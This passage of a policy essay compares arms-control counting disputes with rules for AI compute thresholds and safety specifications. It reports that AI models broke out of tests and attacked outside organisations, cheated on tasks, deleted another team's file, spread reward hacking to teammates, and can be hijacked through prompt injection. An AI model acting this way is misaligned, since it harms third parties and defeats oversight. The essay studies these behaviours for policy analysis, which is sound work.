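|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 4.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| That, plus writing the text the student learned from | 6.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| That, plus writing the discarded text (the EU guidelines) | 1.28 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| That, plus the teacher's own training | 1.33 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

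California's definition does not mention synthetic data, so a developer there would probably use the first row. In Europe, the student is over the threshold only because the compute spent generating the unused text counts. If its developer published all four trillion tokens, the compute used to generate them would no longer count, and the total would fall back to 4.8 × 10^24. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. That is a fair reason, but it means that whether the same student is over the threshold can depend on whether the text has been published.

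If the count leaves out the teacher's training, the burden falls on the company that built the teacher, which has to comply with the rules for a very large model while a competitor can obtain some of the same abilities and stay below the threshold. Including the teacher's training moves the burden to developers who use the teacher, including universities and small firms. A thesis project that used a thousand of the teacher's answers would count as 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If ten developers used the same teacher, they would report its training ten times.

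The European rule may also treat a company's own small models differently from a competitor's. The European Commission considers whatever a developer builds from one large training run to be part of the same model, though it says that distillation makes the boundary between models hard to draw. A company that distils its own large model might therefore keep its full duties for the small version, while a competitor that trained on the same outputs would have a new model, with its training compute counted separately.

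*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's computation toward the total for distilled versions in general. This is hard to reconcile with the annex, which lists the parent model's training among the computation developers need not count. But it may be close to the practical result when a company distils its own model.

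### The American accusations

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

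The governments were arguing about fairness and property, and neither was proposing a way to count computation. But if they ever negotiated a limit, the United States would want a Chinese student model's total to include at least some of the computation used to train its American teacher model, and China would want to count only the computation its own companies had used.

Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason those models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Counting only the student's training badly understates what Chinese companies have gained if the official is right, but adding the teacher's whole training run would overstate it if the other two are right.

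The European compromise of counting only the compute the teacher uses to write the text would make little difference here. Suppose a company collects 20 million answers of 2,000 tokens each from the trillion-parameter teacher. Writing them takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the European threshold. The company also may not know the teacher's size, in which case it could only guess at the figure. The teacher's owner has records of who asked for what, but customers can use false accounts, and the Chinese side would have little reason to trust records kept by its American competitors.

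### Models under test in the laboratory

A counting rule matters only for models that the law covers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. The EU's AI Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

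Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

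Lawyers who doubt that the Commission has jurisdiction point out that both incidents happened during tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg about the planned investigations thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's guidelines give that view some support. They define a model's lifecycle as starting at the beginning of its main training run and require developers to assess systemic risks throughout. They also treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a service it sells.

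Pistillo (2025), in the detailed legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover even models a company never releases. OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in.

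The answer may depend on how OpenAI trained and used that model. If it came from the same main training run as a product on sale in Europe, the Commission can argue that it was the same model and that the duties already applied. If it came from a separate run and OpenAI used it only for research, the case for the exemption looks much stronger. A company that also used such a model for everyday product work would find it harder to claim the exemption, because research would not be the model's "sole" purpose.

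Without the exemption, researchers could do little, because every experiment would need the paperwork of a finished product. But the exemption depends on why a company is using a model, which the company knows far better than a regulator does. Pistillo notes that California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Its threshold is higher than Europe's, but it covers use inside laboratories more clearly.

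A broad research exemption would be a serious gap in an agreement between rival governments, because the models they worry about most might never go on sale. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion makes sense in a law about the European market, but it would defeat much of the purpose of a security agreement.

### Chips built to fit the limit

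American chip controls show how quickly a company can design around a threshold. They are openly one-sided, since their purpose is to restrict China. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling China any chip that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing performance. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles.

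Link speed was a reasonable thing to measure because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, while a chip for video games can work mostly alone. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia, the leading maker, could avoid it by changing one. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800.

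| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence for China, October 2022 rule | Licence for China, October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H800 had more than three times the threshold performance but was still legal to sell. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The chip's slower links made training harder, but DeepSeek's engineers organised the work around that limit.

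In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped using link speed as a criterion. It required a licence for chips scoring 4,800 or more, and for chips scoring 1,600 or more if their performance per square millimetre, or performance density, was high enough. The density test stopped companies from selling several small chips in place of one large one. A lower tier of restrictions began at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

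Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9. It was weak for training, but its memory moved data faster than the H100's, which is useful for running a finished model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, this time because of its memory and link speeds. That summer it agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in return for a share of the revenue.

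In January 2026 the department offered case-by-case review for chips scoring below 21,000 with memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, is under both limits. President Donald Trump had already said he would allow H200 sales in return for a quarter of the revenue, so the new limits seem to have followed a decision about which products to sell.

Nvidia acted legally when it built chips to the limit, as navies did when they built cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons. The Commerce Department could close the first gap in about a year because it did not need China's agreement. Under a treaty, the country that benefited from such a gap would have to consent to closing it.

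Chip scores and training totals also treat low-precision arithmetic differently. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same performance score for both. But the EU counts every operation equally, so an hour of 8-bit training can add twice as many operations toward the 10^25 threshold as an hour of 16-bit training. Companies short of chips have the most reason to train in 8-bit, as DeepSeek did for V3. A treaty that used the EU count would therefore disfavor a method that export controls encouraged.

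### A draft treaty with a lower limit

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, have drafted a treaty that would limit training computation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

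The low chip limit is meant to make secret training slow. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 operations a year, so they would need five years to reach the threshold for the ban. But they could pass the reporting threshold in less than three weeks, so inspectors might miss smaller runs.

The ban would bind the leading developers in both countries first. Its threshold of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of Europe's and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek's V3 used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. That is well under the European threshold but more than three times the draft's limit. Universities and smaller companies would mostly face the reporting rule until they tried to catch up with the leading developers.

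The equal limit would still affect the two countries differently, because the draft aims to preserve access to existing AI applications. A country that already had better models could keep using them, while its rival could no longer train a large model to match them. This resembles the argument over "existing naval strength" in 1921, when counting unfinished ships helped the United States. But the country with more advanced chips would give up more of what it could have built.

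Scher and colleagues partly address existing models with a separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training is the further training that turns a basic model into a useful assistant or agent. Without this limit, a company that already had a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could use almost another 10^24 FLOP to improve it. The limit reduces that advantage, but the company can still use up to 10^23 FLOP to improve a model that its rivals are not allowed to build.

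Distillation would be one way for the rival to catch up. A student model with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, would need only 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which falls in the reporting range. If the negotiators added the compute used to train the teacher, the student would be far over the ban threshold. The country with the stronger existing models would have a good safety argument for counting the teacher's compute, but counting it would also protect that country's lead.

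## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Governments and regulators have written one-sided rules using every part of a counting rule, from the baseline for battleships to the unit of account for AI training. In the table, "evidence of intent" means evidence that the proposer wanted the unequal effect, however large or small that effect was.

| Case | Part in dispute | Proposal | Stated reason | Unequal effect | Evidence of intent | Result |
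|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1921 | Baseline | United States: count work done on unfinished ships | Avoids arguing over national needs | Cut Japan's share by up to 12 points | Suggestive: a US Navy plan already had Japan at 60% | Japan took 60% and a freeze on Pacific bases |
| Ship weight, 1922 | Measurement condition | Probably the United States: leave out fuel | Pacific distances | Helped navies with long-range ships | Weak: one modern account | Adopted |
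| Cruisers, 1929 | Unit of account | United States: convert ships to equivalent tons | Parity for unlike fleets | Depended on the weights | Mixed: Washington kept its weights from the British | Dropped for separate quotas |
| Backfire, 1975–79 | Category boundary | United States: count it as a heavy bomber | It could reach America | Only Moscow would have had to scrap weapons | Fairly strong: Washington avoided the refuelling argument to protect its tankers | Uncounted, with a promise of 30 a year |
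| Cruise missiles, 1974–79 | Category boundary, measurement condition | Soviet Union: 600 km limit. United States: measure in a straight line | Soviet: unclear. American: fuel for detours | The limit hit America hardest; the measure allowed longer-range missiles | Little for Moscow, suggestive for Washington | No cap on air-launched missiles; range means distance flown |
| Multiple warheads, 1977–79 | Attribution rule | United States: one test classifies a whole type | Nobody could see inside missiles | Overcounted two Soviet missile fields | Points to sincerity: a private American note admits poor evidence | Adopted |
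| Bombers, 1991 | Attribution rule | United States: count about half the cruise missiles a bomber can carry | Slow weapons are safer | Favoured America, which had more bomber weapons | Mixed: a fuller count was practicable | Adopted |
| Autonomous weapons, 2018–26 | Category boundary | China: cover only weapons that meet five conditions | Bans "unacceptable" systems | Spares nearly everything major powers want | No internal papers | No treaty yet |
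| EU training threshold | Unit of account | European Union: 10^25 FLOP | Large models may pose systemic risk | Binds the leading companies first | None | In force |
| Chip controls, 2022–23 | Category boundary | United States: licences above set speeds | To restrict China | Falls on China by design | Openly declared | Nvidia built chips under the limits; Washington rewrote them |

When a rival accepted a one-sided rule in a treaty, it usually got something in return, though the rule on fuel may be an exception. Japan got the freeze on Pacific bases, Gromyko got an assurance about heavy missiles, and START I applied its discount to 30 more bombers for Moscow than for Washington. A definition can therefore look more unfair on its own than the whole treaty does.

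### Conditions that recur

Two governments with identical forces would have much less to argue about, because any rule would restrict them equally at first. In *START*, a study for the US Army War College, Kennedy (1983) blamed the slow progress of nuclear talks on differences in forces, geography, doctrine and bureaucratic politics. Similar differences separated the American and British navies in 1927.

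Private knowledge matters because it lets a weapon's owner predict a rule's effects better than a rival can. Soviet officers knew how much fuel the Backfire carried, while American analysts had to estimate it from photographs. Hidden properties make disputes over rules worse, but governments can also argue about things everyone can see, as they did in 1921 over whether to count unfinished battleships in dockyards.

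Negotiators also need a text they can defend at home. SALT II had domestic critics on both sides. Paul Nitze told senators that "despite the superficial appearance of equality, the agreements are unequal", while three liberal senators complained that the treaty did not reduce weapons enough.

The demand for equality may have made definitions more important. *Politics over Promise* (Miller, 1984) reports that after SALT I gave Moscow a higher limit on missile launchers, Congress passed the Jackson Amendment, which required equality in any later treaty. American negotiators then could not easily offer Moscow a higher total to compensate for American aircraft near Soviet borders. They could still bargain over what counted toward the total, and they soon spent years arguing over whether to count one type of bomber.

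### Steering competition toward one's strengths

Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that governments often negotiate for military advantage as well as for disarmament or stability. They can seek advantage by asking for stricter limits on a rival, or by proposing an equal limit on something the rival does better. In *Competitive Arms Control*, Maurer (2022) used newly opened archives to argue that seeking advantage was a central American purpose in SALT I.

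His best evidence concerns missile defence. In 1969 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, wanted 12 sites for shooting down incoming missiles. The Senate came within one vote of refusing to fund even the first phase. Laird then favoured a strict limit, which would hold the Soviet Union to the two sites that Congress was willing to allow. In April 1970 Washington proposed one or two sites each, and Moscow accepted the principle. Laird later believed that Congress would eventually pay for four sites, and the Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. Moscow insisted on equality, and the 1972 treaty allowed two each.

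The Pentagon's preferred rule changed with the number of sites it expected Congress to fund, which is hard to explain by a concern for verification or stability. Kissinger also wrote in a 1969 memo that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Together, these are strong evidence that officials wanted an advantage. But the treaty's numbers were equal, so the evidence does not show that they got one.

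If Maurer (2018) is right in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, we would expect governments to try to limit their rivals' strengths and exempt their own. The American refusal to count aircraft based near the Soviet Union fits this pattern. Maurer adds the INF Treaty, which did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, where the United States was stronger. Moscow had rejected more obvious attempts, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have let the United States keep its nuclear weapons in return for a promise of eventual disarmament, while barring every other country from building any.

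Maurer suggests that a rival might sign an unequal agreement because it is deceived, has a weak leader who needs a success, gets a different advantage in return (as Japan did with the Pacific bases), or has different expectations about the future.

Maurer's explanation is hard to test without internal papers because different motives can lead to the same rule. For instance, American officials may have wanted the discount on Soviet bombers because they sincerely thought slow weapons were safer, or because they wanted Moscow to compete in the air, where the United States was ahead.

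The cruiser talks fit less well, because to get a treaty Washington gave up three of the heavy cruisers its admirals wanted. Maurer also recommends this competitive approach to American officials, including for limits on AI, so he has some reason to emphasise its successes.

### What rivals can check

Arms races are expensive, yet rivals seldom agree to stop them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because each side must see enough to catch cheating, but neither can reveal so much that it becomes easier to attack, and often no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

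Their model gives the minimum level of monitoring that would deter a cheat. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to build banned weapons succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer the potential cheat beyond what it would get without a deal. G is what the cheat would gain from the weapons, and k is what an attempt costs.

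Suppose S is 5, G is 20 and k is 0.5. If λ is 10 per cent, the other side must be able to detect about 22 per cent of unfinished attempts. If λ is 20 per cent, it must detect 62.5 per cent. Weapons that a country can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring. When spies and satellites cannot detect that many attempts, the country has to admit inspectors, who may learn other secrets.

This explains rather well which weapons governments managed to limit. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. In 1932 the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. But Britain opposed inspections of its other forces, partly because they would reveal how small its stocks of war material were. The powers never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Satellites later let governments count missile launchers without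 inspectors.

The need for monitoring explains the choice of definition less well. Hughes could have used finished battleships as the baseline, which were at least as easy to count as unfinished ones. Monitoring also did not require START I's discount for bombers.

Tonnage is another awkward case. The Admiralty believed that other countries would easily detect a large excess, but Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent. Governments also accepted some promises they could hardly check, such as Brezhnev's statement about the Backfire's range. Accepting his statement fits the model if cheating would have gained Moscow little, which is plausible because its missiles could already reach the important American targets.

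Coe and Vaynman also give a reason to be careful about inferring intent from a refusal. Iraq suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Captured recordings show Saddam Hussein and his officials discussing whether inspections would endanger the regime. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so they had reason to worry. Similarly, a government that rejects a neutral counting rule may be protecting its secrets, even if the rule it prefers also favours it.

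### Verification and bargaining at home

Some definitions may simply reflect what a government can verify and what its own officials will accept. Miller's 1984 article describes American arms control proposals as the result of bargaining among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and sometimes individual senators. Carter said that SALT II took as much negotiation inside the United States as with the Soviet Union. Laird and the Joint Chiefs had supported SALT I on the condition that the administration backed a broad programme of new weapons.

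If this view is right, a proposal should change when the coalition behind it changes, even if the rival's forces stay the same. Kissinger's reversal on the Backfire fits this prediction. Croker reports that Schlesinger, then Secretary of Defense, doubted the bomber could be counted but told the chief negotiator to "try it anyway". Schlesinger also spent seven hours questioning experts on whether it was a heavy bomber, and could not change their minds. So the demand had a technical basis, though Schlesinger did not expect it to succeed.

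Officials can also become attached to a weapon they first wanted partly for bargaining. The Soviet Union refused to discuss cruise missiles early in SALT I, and according to Huisken, American officials concluded that Moscow had little reason to reconsider until the United States had comparable ones. As the Pentagon and the NATO allies found more uses for the American missile, negotiators had less freedom to trade it away.

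Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is difficult only because rivals refuse the close monitoring that would satisfy sceptics. This claim is too strong. Many critics of the Backfire compromise would have objected even with perfect monitoring, because they wanted the treaty to count the bomber.

Verification and domestic politics don't explain everything either. American F-111s in England were about as easy to count as the bombers that SALT II covered, so difficulty of verification doesn't explain why they were left out. Alliance politics explains part of the exemption, but American officials also knew how useful the aircraft were. Miller focuses on the United States because he had little evidence about Soviet politics, though he cites a private Soviet claim that Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" to get the Vladivostok agreement.

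Of the three explanations, Coe and Vaynman's is the best guide to whether rivals can reach a deal at all, but it usually leaves several workable definitions to choose from. Maurer's and Miller's explanations better explain that choice. The missile defence case supports both, because the Pentagon wanted an advantage but changed its demands when it expected Congress to change its mind.

### Did the proposers gain?

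The clearest lasting gain is the American exemption for aircraft based near the Soviet Union, which survived from SALT I through START I. Maurer also points out that START I made Moscow scrap half its heavy missiles and cut its missile throw-weight by nearly half. The United States had no heavy missiles and was already below the weight limit. It is hard to say how much the United States gained from these cuts, because the Soviet Union collapsed a few months after signing, and Russia might have had to retire many of the missiles anyway.

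A favourable rule may also add little to an advantage that a country already has. Some of the critics Maurer discusses think that arms control merely ratifies the existing balance. If they are right, Hughes's choice of baseline may have mattered little, unless Congress would have left the American ships unfinished.

Cheating can reduce the gain too. A paper from NIPP (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States tends to comply with agreements long after its opponents have stopped. It did stay in the INF Treaty for five years after accusing Russia of a violation, although it kept its missiles on ships and aircraft throughout.

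Countries can also build more of whatever a treaty does not count. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads. By Miller's figures, the number of deployed American warheads doubled between 1971 and 1980, and the number of Soviet ones tripled. The American lead still grew in absolute terms. For example, if the United States had started with 250 warheads and the Soviet Union with 100, they would have ended with 500 and 300. The lead would have grown from 150 to 200 while the ratio fell from 2.5 to about 1.7. Officials could therefore describe the decade as an American gain by citing the difference, or as a Soviet gain by citing the ratio.

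A limit can still have benefits despite this kind of substitution. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the naval treaties reduced spending on large warships for more than a decade, even though other kinds of arming continued. Governments did not necessarily spend all the savings on cruisers and carriers.

New technology can change which side a rule favors. Counting launchers at first suited the United States, which was ahead in fitting several accurate warheads to each missile. The Pentagon strongly opposed a ban on such warheads during SALT I, and Laird told Nixon privately that the country could "still keep ahead". But Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads once the Soviet Union mastered the technology. American critics of SALT II soon complained that it did not limit missile size.

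Something similar happened with bombers. After the Vladivostok summit, Kissinger predicted that Moscow would probably give up its bombers to stay under the new ceiling, and the United States had already been cutting its air defences. Instead, the Soviet Union built the Backfire bomber and began testing a long-range cruise missile from it.

The missile defence treaty also became less convenient for Washington. In 1972 it limited Soviet defences at a time when Congress would not pay for many American ones. By the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop much more advanced defences, which the treaty restricted. Distillation could likewise weaken a limit on training computation that now favours the country with the strongest AI models.

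### Why famous disputes are a biased sample

Historians write about definitions that caused trouble. The four bombers that SALT II listed by name attracted far less attention than the Backfire. Suppose a treaty has 100 definitions, of which five cause a public quarrel, and negotiators designed four of those five to hurt the other side. A history of the quarrels would find bad intent in 80 per cent of cases. If the other 95 definitions were innocent, the true figure would be 4 per cent. (These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have made such a count for a real treaty.)

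The set of cases is also biased in the other direction. Rivals may reject the most one-sided proposals early, as Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, or officials may never make them because they expect a refusal. Talks that fail before anyone drafts a text leave no definition to compare with those in signed treaties. Coe and Vaynman stress how rare successful agreements are, so many cases could be missing.

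Later politics affects how people interpret the surviving cases. *Miller on Trachtenberg and Jervis on SALT* (2023) discusses an essay by the political scientist Robert Jervis on how understandings of SALT changed with the political and intellectual climate. American archives are also much more open than Soviet ones, and nearly all the internal evidence of intent in these cases comes from Washington. Soviet officials may have made similar calculations in papers that historians have not seen.

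## How the same moves could appear in a negotiated AI safety specification

Rival governments have never negotiated a formal safety specification for AI, so predicting how they would bargain over one requires inventing the clauses and arguing by analogy with ships, bombers and missiles. But the measurements such clauses would depend on already exist, and some of them change a great deal when the tester changes one condition.

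### A limit per agent or per fleet

Suppose two states want to limit how often their AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) break into other people's computers. Neither can promise that this will never happen, so they negotiate over a probability. State A runs 10,000 agents, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a break-in per hour. State B runs 100 agents, each with a one-in-100,000 chance per hour. Multiplying the number of agents by the chance per agent gives each fleet's expected number of break-ins per hour.

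| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10,000 | 100 |
| Chance of a break-in per agent per hour | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected break-ins per hour, whole fleet | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Limit of five in a million per agent per hour | Passes | Fails |
| Limit of 0.005 expected break-ins per hour per fleet | Fails | Passes |

Choosing between these limits means choosing a unit of account. Under the per-agent limit, B has to halve its agents' error rate and A doesn't have to change anything. Under the fleet limit, A has to halve its error rate or switch off 5,000 agents, while B could add 400 agents at its current error rate.

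A can fairly say that its agents are ten times safer and that it shouldn't be penalized because its economy uses more of them. B can reply that the victims care about the total, and that A's fleet causes about 88 break-ins a year, compared with nine for B's.

The result also depends on the exact per-agent limit. A passes and B fails at any limit between one and ten in a million. Both pass at 20 in a million, and both fail at 0.5 in a million.

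B could also meet the per-agent limit by splitting each agent into ten smaller ones, each doing a tenth of the work at a tenth of the risk. It would then have 1,000 agents with a one-in-a-million chance each. All of them would pass, but B would still cause nine break-ins a year. A per-agent limit therefore needs a definition of "agent", especially since software is much easier to divide than a battleship.

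Even proving compliance can take one state longer than the other. If agents run for n hours in total without a break-in, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n per hour. Confirming a limit of five in a million therefore takes 600,000 agent-hours. If each state can test only as many agents at once as it normally runs, A finishes in 60 hours and B needs 250 days, even if B has made its agents perfectly safe. B could go faster with more chips, but it may not have them. A could also fail to confirm the limit on its first try, because agents with its true rate have about a 45 per cent chance of at least one break-in in 600,000 agent-hours.

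### Where to set the limit

Real agents differ by much more than A's and B's do. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using.

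Suppose a treaty adopted this test unchanged. At a limit of 5 per cent, only models from OpenAI or Anthropic would pass. A limit of 10 per cent would also admit Google's Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0 per cent. The four open-weight models in the test, whose trained parameters anyone can download, scored between 16.6 and 44.1 per cent, so the limit would have to be about 45 per cent to admit them all.

According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the open models that did badly came from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot. The last two are Chinese companies, so Beijing could reasonably see a 5 per cent limit as one-sided. But it would also exclude American models from Google, Nvidia and xAI, and an American negotiator could truthfully say that an agent that cheats in one run out of six is not safe to leave unsupervised.

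The measurements are uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. It passes a 5 per cent limit if the limit applies to the central estimate, but fails if its owner has to show that the whole interval is below the limit. The stricter rule makes sense for a dangerous system, but it favours owners who can afford more test runs, since these narrow the interval.

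Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but a government whose models failed could not check whether the scenarios happened to favor someone else's models. That government might also point out that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although the company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

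### Which acts and which models

Negotiators would have to draw two category boundaries, one around the acts they prohibit and one around the models they cover.

A might propose to prohibit only "severe damage". *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, gives some idea of what this would leave out. It collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts, and classes 622 as destructive actions, 237 as unauthorised access and only 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI model sorted them, so the proportions are rough. Still, a state whose agents make many small mistakes would gain a lot from the word "severe". The word also has a legitimate purpose, because a treaty between great powers should probably not cover every deleted file.

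Choosing a different harm can also reverse which models look safer. Gray Swan tests indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent that reads it. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting this, though they cheated more than OpenAI's. A government whose companies' models had similar results would want the treaty to cover hijacking and leave out cheating.

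Some governments might want to add political harms to the specification. A clause against AI systems that "undermine social stability" would require little change from a state that already censors its chatbots, but a great deal from one that lets them discuss politics freely. The clause's sponsor could cite a real worry about foreign propaganda, but the other side would probably still refuse.

A specification that prohibits "cheating" has to define the term. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, this included attacking unrelated systems and searching the internet for solutions. A government could agree that the first is prohibited but argue that the second is just research. Someone also has to judge each case, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*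 (Efroni, 2026) warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable. It instead proposes planting detectable shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can count how often agents take them. This removes the need for a judge, but whoever plants the shortcuts decides which kinds of cheating the test will find.

The second boundary could limit the treaty to models that a company offers to outside customers. That would burden a country whose developers sell everything they build more than one whose developers keep their strongest models for their own use. The sponsor could argue that counting every break-in during a test would make a state that tested its models thoroughly report more break-ins than one that did no testing.

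Evaluators can at least assess internal models if their owners cooperate. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarises a pilot in which METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. All four companies had agreed to take part, but a laboratory with secrets to protect from a rival government would be much less willing.

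### Tools, time and teammates in a test

A specification would probably use capability tests to decide which models need the strictest guarantees, since a model that can't write working attack code needs less supervision than one that can. The scores depend heavily on how the tests are run. This is well documented for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions. A test of hacking skill could have the same problem, although ARC-AGI-3 itself does not measure danger.

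Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in one setup and 70.3 per cent in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The other, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, so that it can build on earlier work. Google's Gemini 4 Argon's score rose from 49.8 to 97.5 per cent with an adapter.

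Suppose a treaty put extra restrictions on any model that scored above 75 per cent. In the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 would be restricted, at 81.2 per cent, but Astra and Argon would not. With adapters, Astra and Argon would be restricted too. Both setups are defensible, because the standard one compares different companies' models on equal terms and the one with adapters is closer to what a determined user could get out of a model.

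Reasoning effort also matters, but how much depends on the setup. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 per cent in the standard setup at medium effort and 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4 per cent at both. A delegation could therefore concede on reasoning effort in exchange for its preferred setup and lose almost nothing.

Owners also know best how to make their own models score well or badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertised a score of 99.9 per cent when the model launched. Under a treaty that restricted high-scoring models, the company would have had a strong reason to prefer 62.7.

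Another condition is whether the tester runs agents alone or in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 per cent of those that saw a cheat accepted then cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. If a tenth of the agents had such a neighbour, the average rate would be 6.2 per cent, about three times the rate among agents without one.

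A clause that required testers to run each agent alone would suit A, whose 10,000 agents might well work in teams. Solo tests would also be cheaper and easier to reproduce. But if working together tripled the chance of a break-in, A's fleet would cause 0.03 break-ins an hour rather than 0.01. Vaid studied cheating on coding tests, where agents had a reason to copy whatever passed. Break-ins may spread less easily, but the experiments still make it look unsafe to multiply a solo rate by the size of the fleet.

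### Fixed numbers for whole classes of model

Negotiators could not test every agent, so they might copy SALT II's type rule for multiple warheads and assign every copy of a model the worst rate any copy had shown.

Suppose 100 of A's 10,000 agents work in a riskier setting, where each has a one in 10,000 chance of a break-in per hour. A's true total across all its agents is then about 0.02 expected break-ins an hour. If all 10,000 count at the worst rate, A's official total is 1 an hour, 50 times too high. The rule would burden any state that uses one model for many purposes. Its justification is the same as in 1979, because inspectors can't watch every copy and the owner could move one from a safe job to a risky one overnight.

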